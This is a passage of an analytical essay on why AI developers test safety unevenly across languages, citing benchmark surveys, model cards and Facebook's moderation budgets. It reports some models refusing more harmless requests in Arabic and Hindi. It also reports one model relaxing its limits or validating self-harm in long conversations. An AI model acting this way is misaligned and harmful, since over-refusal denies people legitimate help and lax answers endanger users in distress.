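Ranking dangers by severity also differs from ranking them by risk, because risk depends on likelihood too. If a biological attack would kill a million people, a safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of one by 1 in 100,000 saves ten lives a year on average. If it lowers the chance by 1 in 1,000, it saves a thousand. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well, so a developer cannot show that its next million dollars does more good in testing models for weapons risks than in preventing suicides among Hindi speakers. But it can reasonably say that the danger is no longer remote. Anthropic believes that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

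A developer that is right to put weapons first must still decide how to divide the rest of its effort, and a threshold for biological weapons does not help it decide whether to test responses about suicide in Korean or Bengali. Severity therefore explains a good deal about how developers divide effort between kinds of danger, and it is a sound reason to measure dangerous abilities in English. It does not justify testing safeguards against severe misuse mainly in English, and it cannot explain which languages get tests for harm to users. That choice may depend as much on the supply of data and experts as on revenue.

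## The view that data and expertise set the pattern

Developers may test French before Hausa because good French tests already exist. Adding a language may take days if it already has a test set, qualified reviewers and a reliable model judge, but it takes a research project if it has none of these. Two languages could therefore get very different amounts of safety effort even if they brought in the same revenue and carried the same risk.

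Most of these shortages are older than any AI product. A language accumulates text when schools teach in it, officials write in it and publishers sell books in it. Occhini and colleagues ranked languages by the number of models available and found that the number falls much more steeply after about 116th place. Nearly all the languages above that point are official languages of states or international bodies.

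They also found that languages with a Bible translation tend to have more models, in a regression that controlled for the number of speakers and the amount of data in two large collections. Translators produced those Bibles to spread a religion, so this is useful evidence that the supply of text matters independently of the market. It isn't conclusive, because languages with a Bible may also be more likely to have a standard spelling and schools that teach it.

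### What safety researchers study

If data and expertise set the pattern, university researchers, who have nothing to sell, should concentrate on the same languages as companies. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), from Brown University and Cohere, surveyed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 for *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*. They searched for "safe" or "safety" in the abstracts of papers from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for language technology.

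They recorded each paper's topic and languages by hand. If a paper didn't list the languages it covered, they checked the datasets it used. They dropped the 28% that were unrelated to language model safety, which left a little over 200. To check the coding, pairs of annotators labelled the same samples of 20 papers. Their average agreement ranged from 0.80 to 0.96 depending on the question, where 1 is perfect.

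English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. Papers on English alone outnumbered the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Much of that increase reflects the field's growth, since multilingual work grew too. Paper counts also overstate the attention smaller languages get, because researchers usually study English on its own but study languages such as Swahili and Telugu mostly in papers that cover many at once. Afrikaans appears in only one paper, which covers about 30 languages.

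Habit seems to matter as well as supply. Of the papers that dealt only with English, 50.6% never named the language, while all the remaining papers named the languages they covered. A shortage of Hausa data might lead a researcher to work on English, but it wouldn't explain why they didn't name it. Papers on a single language other than English were also 46% more likely than English-only papers to appear in workshops. Yong and colleagues think such work may face a higher barrier at the more prestigious conferences, though some authors may prefer a workshop on their own subject.

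Chinese is a problem for the data view because it has plenty of text and researchers but gets only about a tenth of the attention that English does. Part of the gap may come from the choice of venues, because researchers in large countries can publish elsewhere. For example, Blasi and colleagues note that Japan's national society published 396 papers at its own 2020 conference. But Yong and colleagues chose ACL venues because they considered them more linguistically diverse than the main machine-learning conferences, where the concentration on English may be even greater.

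The survey weakens the claim that revenue alone produces the pattern, but it doesn't rule out the influence of wealth. Yong and colleagues didn't sort papers by the authors' employers, and companies also publish in this field, including Cohere, which took part in the survey. Wealth can also support research through public university budgets, as in Denmark.

### What the available tests contain

Mustafa and Wu scored the 37 benchmarks in their review on nine dimensions, from 0 (absent or minimal) to 2 (systematic).

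| Dimension | Average, 27 safety benchmarks | Average, 10 ability benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Data from native speakers | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| Dialects and mixed languages | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Attention to scarce data | 1.33 | 1.70 |
| Cultural adaptation | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Local categories of harm | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Community involvement | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| Separate results for each language | 1.44 | 1.80 |
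| Measurement of over-refusal | 0.93 | – |
| Usefulness for deployed systems | 0.78 | – |

When both authors scored the same 12 benchmarks, they gave the same score 51% of the time and were within one point of each other 92% of the time, so small differences in the table mean little. The low score for dialects and mixed languages matters more. Of the 27 safety benchmarks, 18 made no allowance for either, although millions of South Asians mix Hindi and English online.

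Only eight of the 37 benchmarks consisted entirely of material from native speakers. Two were complete translations from English, two were fully synthetic, and the other 25 combined methods. Translation was still the most common method overall. PolyGuard, the largest multilingual collection for safety training in the review, has 1.91 million samples, 77% of them machine-translated from English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and also found that dataset builders rely mainly on translation. African languages had fewer safety benchmarks than the languages of the other multilingual regions it covered.

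Translation takes more work in some languages than in others. LinguaSafe, a safety test in 12 languages, initially had translation error rates of 71% in Bengali and 36% in Malay, which revision by models and people cut to 12% and 3%. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) describes a project that put Hausa and Swahili through identical steps. The project's translated policy material scored 93 for quality in Swahili but 66 in Hausa, below its threshold for acceptance. The same effort produced less usable material in Hausa, as one would expect if data and expertise set the pattern.

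Tests by native speakers were most plentiful in languages such as Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali, where Mustafa and Wu found that institutions had invested in them. Central Asian languages, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and many languages of sub-Saharan Africa had very few. Bengali has safety tests because people set out to write them, even though data in the language is scarce and most of its speakers are poor.

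Onuoha and colleagues also audited 20 datasets for their Hausa, Swahili and French content and found that published descriptions overstated the supply. One Hausa dataset's description lists 17,150 labelled tweets that were never released, and a Swahili collection of 101,014 posts reuses material from three other datasets in the audit.

They found no data written by native speakers on self-harm or sexual content in either Hausa or Swahili. Both languages do have hate-speech data from native speakers, so a general shortage of text doesn't explain the gap. The more likely reason is that nearly all the native material comes from Twitter, where researchers can collect insults that people have already posted. They can't collect private conversations about suicide in the same way, so someone has to write realistic ones. For this kind of user harm, what is missing is paid work by people who know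 both the subject and the language.

### Speakers, incomes and research papers

Blasi and colleagues found that GDP predicted the amount of research on a language better than the number of speakers did. They automatically searched the ACL's archive of more than 60,000 papers for the names and codes of languages, and filtered out false matches for languages whose names are also English words, such as She and Even. They split each country's GDP among its languages according to their shares of the population, so Nahuatl, with 1.7 million speakers, got 1.3% of Mexico's GDP.

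Their statistical models had one part for whether a language appeared in any papers and another for how many. Each part could use GDP, the number of speakers or neither. They compared the models by estimating how well each would predict a language left out of the data. Using GDP in both parts worked best. Using speakers in both was worse by 69.8 points on their measure (standard error 13.2), and using neither was worse by 437.1. GDP was clearly the better predictor, but the number of speakers alone still gave about 84% of the improvement that GDP gave over using neither.

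The contrast can be sharper between individual languages. Among the machine translation studies collected, 25 covered German to English and 33 covered English to German, while only two covered Bengali to English and none covered English to Bengali.

Blasi and colleagues tentatively conclude that economic strength drives the field, but they did not test the amount of text as a rival predictor. Rich speakers write more online and their universities have more money for annotation, so GDP may predict research partly because it predicts the amount of data.

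Their results also suggest that the kind of data matters. They found results for inflection, the task of producing the right form of a word, in over 140 languages, but for question answering in only 17. Inflection needs small, carefully made datasets, which linguists around the world can build together, while question answering needs a great deal of text and computing power. A test of harmful requests is closer to inflection, because a few hundred or a few thousand good items are enough. A lack of web text therefore explains a model's poor Hausa better than it explains a lack of Hausa safety tests.

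Later studies have made similar comparisons using models' performance instead of numbers of papers. *TiEBe* (2025) tests how well models recall notable events from different countries. When the questions were in the local language, accuracy correlated with a country's GDP at 0.77 and only weakly with its population. But there is probably more text about events in rich countries, so this result fits both explanations.

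Hakimov and colleagues ran a fairer test, comparing current models' scores with both each language's economic weight and the amount of text in it on the public web. Among open-weight models, scores rose strongly with the amount of text, with a correlation of 0.72. For the two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, the correlations were only 0.03 and 0.06, and economic weight didn't predict scores any better. Two leading developers therefore seem to have found ways around the shortage of public text, at least in the mostly European languages tested. A developer whose model does well in Maltese can't easily blame a lack of Maltese text for not testing its safeguards in that language, though it may still lack testers who speak it.

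### Whether developers could buy what is missing

If a developer could end a shortage of data or expertise by paying, the shortage is partly the developer's choice. Developers already pay people to write prompts and grade answers, mostly in English, and they could do the same in Hausa.

A test set costs little to produce. Professionals earned between $19 and $54 an hour adapting prompts for RTP-LX, a toxicity test in 28 languages. Its French and Swahili versions have about 1,100 prompts each. If each prompt took ten minutes, adapting them for one language would cost roughly $3,500 to $9,900. Checking, red-teaming and grading would add a lot, but a large developer could afford dozens of languages even at ten times the price.

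Writers are not always hard to find either. Thirty Bengali speakers wrote the 3,000 items of BengaliMoralBench, and 110 Arabic speakers from eight countries supplied 12,000 prompts for AraSafe. OpenAI found 261 Indian experts for IndQA. Skilled annotators may also be available where text is scarce. In AfriHate, a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages, annotators agreed more in Hausa (0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement) than in Swahili (0.55), even though Swahili has more data.

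Money doesn't remove every constraint. AfriHate needed more than 20 institutions, and war interrupted Cohere's collection of Burmese data. Testers with both native fluency and weapons expertise are scarce, and nobody can quickly buy the enormous amount of text a model needs to learn a language. But these limits would not justify a large company going years without ordinary tests for user harm in Bengali.

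Researchers can also entrench existing gaps in data and expertise through the languages they choose. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) sorts African languages into four levels to identify the best candidates for future safety benchmarks. Its criteria include the data available in each language, how well models perform in it, national policy and the views of communities. This approach is sensible for a team with one small grant. But if every team chose this way, the languages with the least data would keep being passed over, even if no one were seeking profit.

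Being ready for language technology is not enough for a language to attract work, either. Occhini and colleagues identified 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, that have fewer than three language technologies or models even though they appear ready for more. A shortage of data can't fully explain why these languages have so few.

### Telling supply and demand apart

Supply also affects demand, because poor service probably shrinks the market, judging by the usage figures from Misra and colleagues. A correlation across languages at one point in time therefore can't show which came first. Occhini and colleagues built one combined measure of data and AI resources and another of education, internet access and general development. Both predicted the number of models, with nearly equal coefficients (0.229 and 0.215). But the data measure included the number of datasets on Hugging Face, which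 partly results from developers' interest in a language.

Cases in which data and income diverge, or in which only one of them changes, would be more informative.

| Case | If supply decides | If the market decides |
|---|---|---|
| Rich speakers, little data | Little safety effort | More effort, including paying for new data |
| Poor speakers, plenty of data | More effort | Little effort |
| A grant pays for a new dataset, revenue stays the same | Effort rises | Little change |
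| Revenue rises, public data stay the same | Little change | Effort rises and developers commission data |

Few languages clearly separate the effect of market size from that of data and expertise. Wu Chinese has about 80 million speakers, many of them in and around prosperous Shanghai, but only ten models. However, most Wu speakers also read Mandarin, so a developer can sell to them without supporting Wu.

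Bengali and Danish are a better pair to compare because they are in the same class for the amount of text. But Bangladesh's economy is about as large as Denmark's, so the comparison needs figures for what developers earn in each language. Mustafa and Wu's review lists two safety benchmarks dedicated to Bengali and none dedicated to Danish. If a shortage of such tests were the only thing holding a developer back, the developer would cover Bengali first.

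Looking at changes over time avoids some of these difficulties. The Lacuna Fund paid for AfriHate, which added hate-speech data in Hausa without raising Hausa speakers' spending on chatbots. If missing data was the obstacle, developers should start reporting hate-speech tests in Hausa sooner than in comparable languages that got no new dataset. If they don't, either something else was the obstacle or the dataset doesn't suit their needs, since it contains labelled tweets rather than requests to put to a model. Advertising in India allows the reverse test. If developers respond by commissioning their own safety data in Hindi and Tamil, lack of demand was limiting their work more than lack of data.

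## What developers' model cards and red-teaming reports disclose

System cards are the main public record of which languages developers cover in their safety tests, though most contain little on the subject. Google refers to "multiple languages" without naming any. Anthropic names seven, but it published less about each of them in September 2026 than it had in February.

### What Anthropic published in February and September

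Anthropic's February card covers Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not its strongest model at the time. It gave the model harmful requests on 15 topics in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, and published a harmless response rate for each language. The rates ranged from 99.10% in Russian to 99.80% in Hindi, with English at 99.39%. Anthropic called the variation negligible, which was fair for this model.

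Some older models in the same comparison varied more by language. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful help on 2.98% of harmful requests in Korean, about twice the 1.42% in English. Its combined rate of 97.89% does not show that difference. Claude Opus 4.6 did worst in English, giving harmful help on 0.90% of requests, and best in Arabic, at 0.13%.

However, Opus 4.6 also refused more harmless requests in Arabic (1.08%) than in English (0.35%). The gap was widest for Claude Opus 4.5, which refused 1.47% of harmless requests in Hindi and 0.20% in English. Both models seem to have been more cautious in Arabic and Hindi whether or not a request was harmful, so people with sensitive but legitimate questions were refused more often. The low failure rates may mean that English safety training carries over well to these languages, or that Anthropic trains its models in them too.

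Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in the same seven languages but published only the combined failure rate. If each language had the same number of prompts, the rate in any one language could be at most seven times the combined rate, which would happen if every failure were in that language. On Anthropic's own chatbot site, 0.47% of harmful requests succeeded, so the maximum for any one language is about 3.3%. Without the standing instructions, which Anthropic adds on its site but not for businesses that build on the model directly, the maximum is about 37%. The true rates are probably much closer to the average, since failure rates were similar across languages in February.

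Anthropic also cut the detail in its knowledge test results. In February it listed each low-resource language separately and compared its models with Google's and OpenAI's, including where its own did worse. Sonnet 4.6 scored 16.2 points lower in its worst language than in English, while Gemini 3 Pro's largest gap was 8.2 points. The weakest results were mostly in Igbo, Chichewa, Yoruba, Shona and Somali, and Anthropic said it was researching ways to improve performance in low-resource languages. The September card gives only averages, which were 94.0% across 42 languages and 93.0% on a separate test in ten Indian languages and English. Because Anthropic cut detail on both ability and safety, it was more likely simplifying the card than hiding a safety problem in one language.

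Anthropic still explains changes in safety by type of harm. Without standing instructions, Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was almost two percentage points below that of the previous model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic traced most of the drop to requests about illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from eating disorders and targeted violence. Three weeks later, in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, it again attributed a slightly lower rate mainly to requests about illegal drugs. Readers cannot tell from these explanations whether Hindi speakers were affected more than English speakers.

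In the training summary of the Fable 5.1 model card, Anthropic warns that output quality varies by language but does not indicate how much. Anthropic released the model's successor, Fable 5.2, on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the new card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful differences in its training summary.

### Harder tests in English only

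By February, Anthropic's models had nearly perfect scores on its ordinary safety tests, so the company built a harder set, which it ran only in English. The new set used synthetic prompts on 14 topics. Its harmful requests were less explicit, and its harmless ones had elaborate justifications and academic framing.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.08% of ordinary harmless requests but 8.50% of the harder ones. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the rate rose from 0.26% to 6.01%. The only Hindi result for Sonnet 4.5 was a 0.13% refusal rate on ordinary requests, so readers could not tell how often it refused more complicated harmless requests in Hindi.

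The Fable 5.1 card has no separate section for harder prompts, but the main test may have become harder. In February, the five models in Anthropic's comparison had combined rates between 97.89% and 99.68%. In September, the rates without standing instructions were between 94.67% and 97.09%. Some of the drop is due to the models being different, but Anthropic also says it routinely updates the test and grades it conservatively. If it moved some of the harder prompts into the main test, Hindi and Arabic now get tougher testing than in February, even though the company publishes less about the results.

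### How much testing each language gets

Anthropic doesn't state how many prompts it uses in each language, but its margins of error give a rough idea. For a simple percentage p with a 95% margin of error e, the number of responses is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

On the chatbot site, Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was 99.53%, with a margin of error of 0.08 points. That implies about 28,000 responses, or 4,000 per language if Anthropic divided them equally. The results for single topics fit this estimate, since the margin for eating disorders implies about 1,700 responses and 16 topics of that size would total roughly 27,500. The estimate is rough because it assumes 95% margins, which Anthropic doesn't specify here, and because the much wider margin on the overall rate without standing instructions doesn't fit it.

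If the estimate is about right, Anthropic already has enough data to publish a useful failure rate for each of the seven languages. With 4,000 responses in one language and a failure rate near 0.5%, the margin of error would be about 0.2 percentage points, small enough to distinguish that language from one that fails 1% of the time.

The number of responses is a less reliable guide to the human work involved. Four thousand responses in Hindi could come from 4,000 different prompts or from 400 prompts that Anthropic ran ten times each. Native speakers could have written the prompts, or a program could have translated them from English. It isn't clear from Anthropic's description of the test how many different prompts it used or how they were produced.

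It also does not report how closely the grading matches the judgement of native speakers of each language. This matters because many of Fable 5.1's failures were subtle. In one case the model declined to name a dose for injecting a drug, then described in detail how to make the injection safer.

### Long conversations

Fable 5.1 did worst on tests whose language Anthropic does not specify. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of cases without standing instructions, and in 94% on the chatbot site. On single requests about the same subject, it responded harmlessly 99.30% of the time without the instructions. Anthropic states that the single-request results include all the tested languages, but does not say this about the conversations.

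These tests are also much smaller. The 60% figure has a margin of error of 14 points, which by the same formula implies around 50 conversations. If Anthropic had spread those over seven languages, each would have had about seven, far too few to compare Korean with English. By the same method, the child safety test had about 140 conversations, and a new test of influence operations has 160. Anthropic would therefore need a much larger test to report separate results for each language, which it would not need for single requests.

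That would be worth paying for, because reviewers found the model's safety judgement least reliable in long conversations. They noted that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had already set. In conversations about self-harm, it sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping, or reinforced a user's fears about seeking help. English results may be a poor guide to how often this happens in Hindi.

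Some of Anthropic's safety work is also tied to particular countries. The standing instructions on its chatbot site direct people with signs of an eating disorder to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, an American organisation, so Hindi or Arabic speakers outside the United States need a different number. Anthropic does not list the languages or countries covered by its election test of 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, although whether a claim about voting is false depends on local rules. Anthropic tests for stereotypes with BBQ, which is in English and designed around American society.

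### What other developers disclose

Google's model cards include a line on multilingual safety but do not name the languages tested. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* describes the test as an automated check of the company's safety policies "across multiple languages" and gives the result only as a change from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Violations fell by 3.1 points on the main text test but rose by 0.1 points on the multilingual one, an increase Google labelled "non-egregious". Without a list of languages, readers cannot tell which ones missed the improvement.

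Google reported that multilingual violations fell by 5.45 points for the later Gemini 3.6 Flash, but this is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A drop from 6% would nearly eliminate violations, while a drop from 40% would still leave them in more than a third of cases. The figure also averages over unnamed languages, so it could reflect large gains in Spanish and none in Bengali.

OpenAI has disclosed more about the languages its testers speak than about the languages they test in. In its 2024 card for GPT-4o, it said it had worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers who between them spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. They may not have tested in all of those languages, and OpenAI did not list them or break down the findings by language. OpenAI also reported ability tests in five African languages, including Hausa and Amharic, in the same card. In its card for GPT-6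 Astra, it did not name any languages for its tests of severe misuse.

For Llama 3.1, an open-weight model released in 2024, Meta listed eight supported languages (English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai) and charted harmful answers and over-refusals in each. It strongly discouraged businesses from using the model in other languages without adding their own training and safeguards. This warning helps a business decide whether to build a product in, say, Bengali, but it leaves the business to pay for the safety work and doesn't protect Bengali speakers who use the model anyway.

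Chinese developers have claimed wider coverage. In 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a filter that screens requests and answers, and said it supports 119 languages and dialects. Support is weaker evidence than a test, because a filter can accept text in a language and still miss most of the harmful content in it. DeepSeek reported test results in the safety report that accompanied its 2025 *Nature* paper on its R1 model. It translated its safety questions into 50 languages, with the full set for common languages and a sample for rarer ones, and compared the results across languages.

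DeepSeek's test had a little over 9,000 questions, an average of fewer than 200 per language. If a model gives harmful answers 3% of the time, 200 questions produce about six, with a margin of error of more than two points either way. A test this size is a practical way to find languages in which the safeguards mostly fail, but it can't reliably distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 3%. DeepSeek ran it without earning much from most of those languages, and larger American companies could afford to do at least as much.

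### Whether Anthropic's languages follow its markets

Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia or mainland China, yet it tests harmful requests in Russian and Mandarin. It reports no such tests in Spanish, German, Japanese or Portuguese, the languages of large or rich countries where it does business. A developer that simply tested the languages that earn it the most would not choose Russian and Mandarin over these four.

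Usage figures support the same conclusion. Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index report put the United States first, with about 22% of Claude use, and India second, with about 7%. Brazil, Japan and South Korea came next, with similar shares. Of those three countries' main languages, only Korean is on the list of languages Anthropic tests. Japan and South Korea are both rich, and both languages have plenty of digital text, so neither market size nor the supply of data explains why Anthropic tests Korean and not Japanese.

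Russian and Mandarin do have paying speakers elsewhere, for example in Kazakhstan, Taiwan and Singapore, but those markets are hardly worth more than Japan, Germany, Brazil and the whole Spanish-speaking world. A better defense of the market view is that a company could use French as a stand-in for the closely related Spanish and Portuguese. The seven languages use six scripts, and only English and French share one. A tester who wanted to see whether safeguards hold up in very different kinds of text might choose a list like this and still care mainly about revenue.

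The list matches numbers of speakers somewhat better. All of the seven languages except Korean are among the world's ten most widely spoken, counting second-language speakers. But the list omits Spanish, Bengali and Portuguese, which are also in the top ten, and Spanish has more speakers than Arabic, French or Russian. A developer trying to prevent the most harm to users would need strong evidence that French results predict Spanish ones before leaving Spanish out.

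The list of languages also partly supports the severity view, since Arabic, Korean, Mandarin and Russian are used by states or armed groups that worry American security agencies. But this test covers topics such as eating disorders and drugs as well as violence, and the list leaves out every low-resource language, where an attacker looking for weak safeguards would have good reason to start.

The amount of available data best explains which languages Anthropic leaves out of its safety tests altogether. In February, the company divided the non-English languages in its 42-language knowledge test into three groups by how much data they have. It runs safety tests in five of the 15 high-resource languages, one of the 14 in the middle group (Hindi), and none of the 12 low-resource ones. But German, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish are in the high-resource group along with Korean and Russian, so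 a lack of data can't explain why Anthropic left them out.

The pattern for low-resource languages also fits the market view, because most of their speakers are poor. Bengali, in the middle group, is more informative. Anthropic uses two tests to measure what its models know in Bengali. On the Indian test, Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.9% in Bengali, less than a point below its English score. At least two dedicated Bengali safety tests exist, according to Mustafa and Wu. Anthropic could therefore test safety in Bengali fairly easily, but it names no safety test in the language.

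If safety work follows market size, developers should test Danish at least as thoroughly as Bengali. Judging by Anthropic's lists, the company tests harmful requests in neither language, which is consistent with that prediction but gives it little support. Contrary to the prediction, both knowledge tests include Bengali but not Danish. Researchers outside Anthropic built those tests, so the choice of languages reflects academic interest more than the company's priorities.

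Anthropic measures ability in 49 languages across the two knowledge tests, but names only seven for harmful requests. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% over 42 of the 49, higher than the 92.9% Sonnet 4.6 scored in English seven months earlier. The average may hide a few weak languages, but the model clearly gives useful answers in many languages for which the company reports no safety results, so poor ability is a weak justification for the shorter list.

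Habit may partly explain Anthropic's choice of languages. The company used the same seven in February and September, though its models improved considerably in between. A fixed list makes models easier to compare, but that is a poor reason never to expand it. Anthropic already warns that its figures for older models change when it updates the test, and it could add Spanish with the same warning.

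Meta and Anthropic, two American developers with access to much the same data and experts, chose quite different languages, which suggests that the choice depends on the company as much as on any general rule. Meta's eight languages included Spanish, German and Portuguese but not Arabic, Mandarin, Korean or Russian, and only English, French and Hindi were also on Anthropic's list. Meta's list fits the market and data views better, since five of its seven languages other than English are major European ones.

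### What a list of languages leaves out

A list of tested languages does not show how much safety work a developer did in each one, or whether it fixed the problems the tests found. Arabic would be listed whether the developer spent a year improving its Arabic safeguards or an afternoon running a translated test.

Omissions are also hard to interpret. Anthropic may test in Spanish without publishing the results, and developers have a legitimate reason to keep some results private. If a company disclosed that its safeguards against weapons requests were weakest in Burmese, attackers would know which language to try. That reason is much weaker for results on over-refusal or responses to people in distress, which would help users and give attackers little.

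Model cards and red-teaming reports are better evidence of what developers choose to disclose than of how they divide their safety work across languages. They are evidence against the simplest version of the view that this work follows market size, since revenue can't explain why Anthropic tests Russian and not Japanese. But they don't rule out that revenue determines how much work developers do after a test finds a problem.

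| Developer and model | Languages named for safety tests | Safety results by language |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | Seven for ordinary requests, English only for harder ones | Yes, for harmful and harmless requests |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | The same seven for single requests, none for long conversations | No, one combined rate |
| Google, Gemini 3 Flash | None, only "multiple languages" | No, only a change from an earlier model |
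| OpenAI, GPT-4o (2024) | None for red-teaming, though the testers spoke 45 languages | No results from red-teaming by language |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | None for biological, chemical and cyber tests | None for those tests |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 (2024) | Eight | Yes, for harmful answers and over-refusal |
| Alibaba, Qwen3Guard (2025) | 119 languages and dialects supported | For some languages |
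| DeepSeek, R1 (2025) | 50 | Yes, from fewer than 200 questions per language on average |

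## What staffing and moderation budgets show

Staff numbers and budgets are more direct evidence of how a company divides its work between languages. The most detailed records come from social media companies. A whistleblower leaked Facebook's records, and European law now requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they have in each official EU language. Removing harmful posts is different work from training a model to refuse harmful requests, but both depend on paying people who understand the language, often to protect users who bring in little revenue.

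### Facebook's misinformation budget

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed thousands of the company's internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to TIME's *The 5 Most Important Revelations From the ‘Facebook Papers’*, 87% of Facebook's global budget for time spent classifying misinformation went to the United States, although North Americans made up only 10% of its daily users. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower’s power*, which carries the findings of a Washington Post investigation, cites a 2020 summary that put the US share of efforts against misinformation at 84%.

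The two reports may rely on different documents or count slightly different work. A third account, Business Insider's *Facebook spent the equivalent of 319 years* (2021), is closer to the higher figure. Citing the Wall Street Journal, it reports that Facebook employees and contractors spent more than 3.2 million hours in 2020 finding, labelling and removing false or misleading information, including 2.8 million hours on content posted in the United States. That is about 87%, so TIME's percentage may come from the same count.

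All three figures cover only misinformation, so they don't show how Facebook divided its work on hate speech or child abuse. They are also broken down by country, not language, so a Spanish post from Texas would count towards the American share. Facebook stepped up its policing for the 2020 US presidential election, so the American share that year was probably higher than usual.

Even so, the gap is enormous. Dividing each share of the work by the matching share of users gives

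(87 / 10) ÷ (13 / 90) ≈ 60

Facebook therefore spent about 60 times as much of this time per user in North America as elsewhere, or about 47 times if the 84% figure is right. One election is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

Revenue may not explain the split either. France and Italy, which are rich and have valuable advertising markets, were in the "Rest of World" group that shared the remaining 16%. Facebook seems to have divided the budget more by whether a country was foreign than by whether it was rich. Its headquarters were in the United States, where politicians and journalists could do it the most damage, so fear of new laws and bad press may have mattered as much as profit per user.

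Business Insider also reports a figure that is better evidence of a commercial motive. Facebook spent three times as long on "brand safety", meaning keeping advertisements away from content that advertisers might object to. It is unclear which total number of hours this is compared with. Even if it is only the 0.4 million hours spent outside the United States, Facebook spent more time on brand safety than on misinformation in all other countries combined.

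Dani Lever, a Facebook spokeswoman, replied that the company had made "progress" abroad. She said it had native speakers reviewing content in over 70 languages and had hired more people with experience of Myanmar and Ethiopia. She dismissed other findings from the documents as lacking context but, according to the Inquirer, did not dispute the 84% or offer another figure. It is hard to tell from the number of languages covered how many hours each one gets. Haugen told British lawmakers that most of the languages Facebook claimed to support got "a tiny fraction of the safety systems that English gets".

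### Ranking countries by risk

At a meeting at the end of 2019, Facebook also sorted the world's countries into tiers by how much protection their upcoming elections needed, according to Platformer's *The tier list*.

| Tier | Countries | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Brazil, India, United States | "War rooms" for continuous monitoring, dashboards of network activity, alerts to election officials |
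| One | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Similar, with fewer resources for enforcement and for alerts outside the election period |
| Two | 22 others | No war rooms |
| Three | All the rest | Review of election material only if moderators escalated it |

Market size explains this list poorly. India and Brazil ranked above Germany. Iran ranked above France and Japan, even though American sanctions restrict business there. The election calendar probably explains some of these choices.

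A separate scheme covered "at-risk countries", where Facebook judged that social cohesion was declining and that its network could spread incitement to violence. Miranda Sissons, the company's director of human rights policy, told Platformer that Facebook allocated resources in line with the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, companies should consider the scale and severity of a harm and whether they can design an effective remedy. This is close to risk-weighted allocation, which distributes effort according to the harm it is expected to prevent.

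But Facebook often lacked the necessary tools in countries it ranked highly. In 2020 it put Myanmar, Pakistan and Ethiopia in its highest-risk group, yet it had no misinformation classifiers (programs that detect a given kind of content) for them. Ethiopia was in a civil war, and Facebook could not automatically screen for hate speech in Amharic or Oromo. India was in tier zero and had 340 million Facebook users, more than any other country. Employees who investigated anti-Muslim content there wrote that much of it "is never flagged or actioned" because Facebook lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers.

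Part of the delay was technical, because Facebook typically took a year after making a country a priority to build hate speech classifiers and improve enforcement. One internal note therefore recommended building classifiers for countries with continuing violence and using quicker tools where the violence was temporary. This is a sensible way to use limited staff, but it leaves a country without a classifier until well after the violence has started. The same team was also responding to an Indian election, clashes in Bangladesh and protests in Pakistan.

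In May 2019 a Facebook employee wrote that spending on outside reviewers was running over budget and that the company would have to cut capacity. To save reviewers' time, Facebook planned to make hate speech harder to report, and to close reports automatically if few people had seen the post or the problem was not severe. Sorting reports by reach and severity puts small languages at a disadvantage because posts in them reach fewer people. It therefore follows risk less closely than it seems to, since a false rumour that only one town reads can still start a riot there.

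Facebook ranked countries partly by risk, but the overwhelming majority of the hours it budgeted for misinformation went to its home country. AI developers publish frameworks that rank dangers by severity, and Facebook's record is a reason not to treat such a ranking as evidence of how a company divides its staff.

### Languages without reviewers or filters

The Associated Press described the effects in several languages in *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (MPR News). Facebook had not translated its pages on hate speech and misinformation into Dari and Pashto, the main languages of Afghanistan, and it had no list of local slurs to build a filter from. Its engineers also struggled to detect reports of abuse from Filipino domestic workers in the Middle East, because its systems could not flag words in Tagalog.

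Facebook removed too much Arabic content, even though Arabic was the third most common language on the platform. Most of the moderators were Moroccan and had trouble with the language's 30 or so dialects, and automated filters produced many false alarms. Facebook found that nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed were wrong. The error rate for all removals was probably lower, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. The company told the Associated Press that it had recruited more staff who knew local dialects but still had "more work to do" on Arabic.

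Chatbots can also fail in both ways, by giving harmful answers or by being overcautious, and Claude Opus 4.6 was overcautious in Arabic. More Arabic-speaking staff could help with either problem, but a count of harmful answers alone would not show whether overcaution had fallen.

The leaked documents are better evidence that these failures happened than of how large the gap with English was. Haugen chose which documents to disclose, and many came from employees whose job was to find problems. English speakers were not well protected either, since Facebook's researchers estimated that the company removed less than 5% of hate speech on the platform.

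### Moderators by language in the European Union

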